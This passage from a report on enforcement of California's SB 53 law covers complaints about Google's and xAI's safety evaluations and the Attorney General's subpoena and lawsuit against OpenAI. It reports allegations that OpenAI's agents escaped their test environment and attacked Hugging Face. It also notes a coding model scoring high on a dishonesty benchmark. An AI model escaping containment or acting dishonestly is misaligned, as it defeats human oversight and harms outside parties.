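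Other complaints concern Google and xAI. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher reports that Google first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had also run further tests confirming the update was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

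The xAI case began before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI set its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. One week later, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. By June 2026, xAI had removed the limit from its framework without a changelog.

None of these complaints seems to have led to a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, the Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating OpenAI. By September it was more open, and Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported that the Attorney General was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and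 said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. A court has not yet tested these allegations.

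The choice of laws makes sense, because Bonta is asking for an injunction as well as penalties, and SB 53 expressly provides only for penalties. The lawsuit also gives the state a way to obtain OpenAI's internal records and compare them with the company's public assurances, which no agency does routinely under SB 53.
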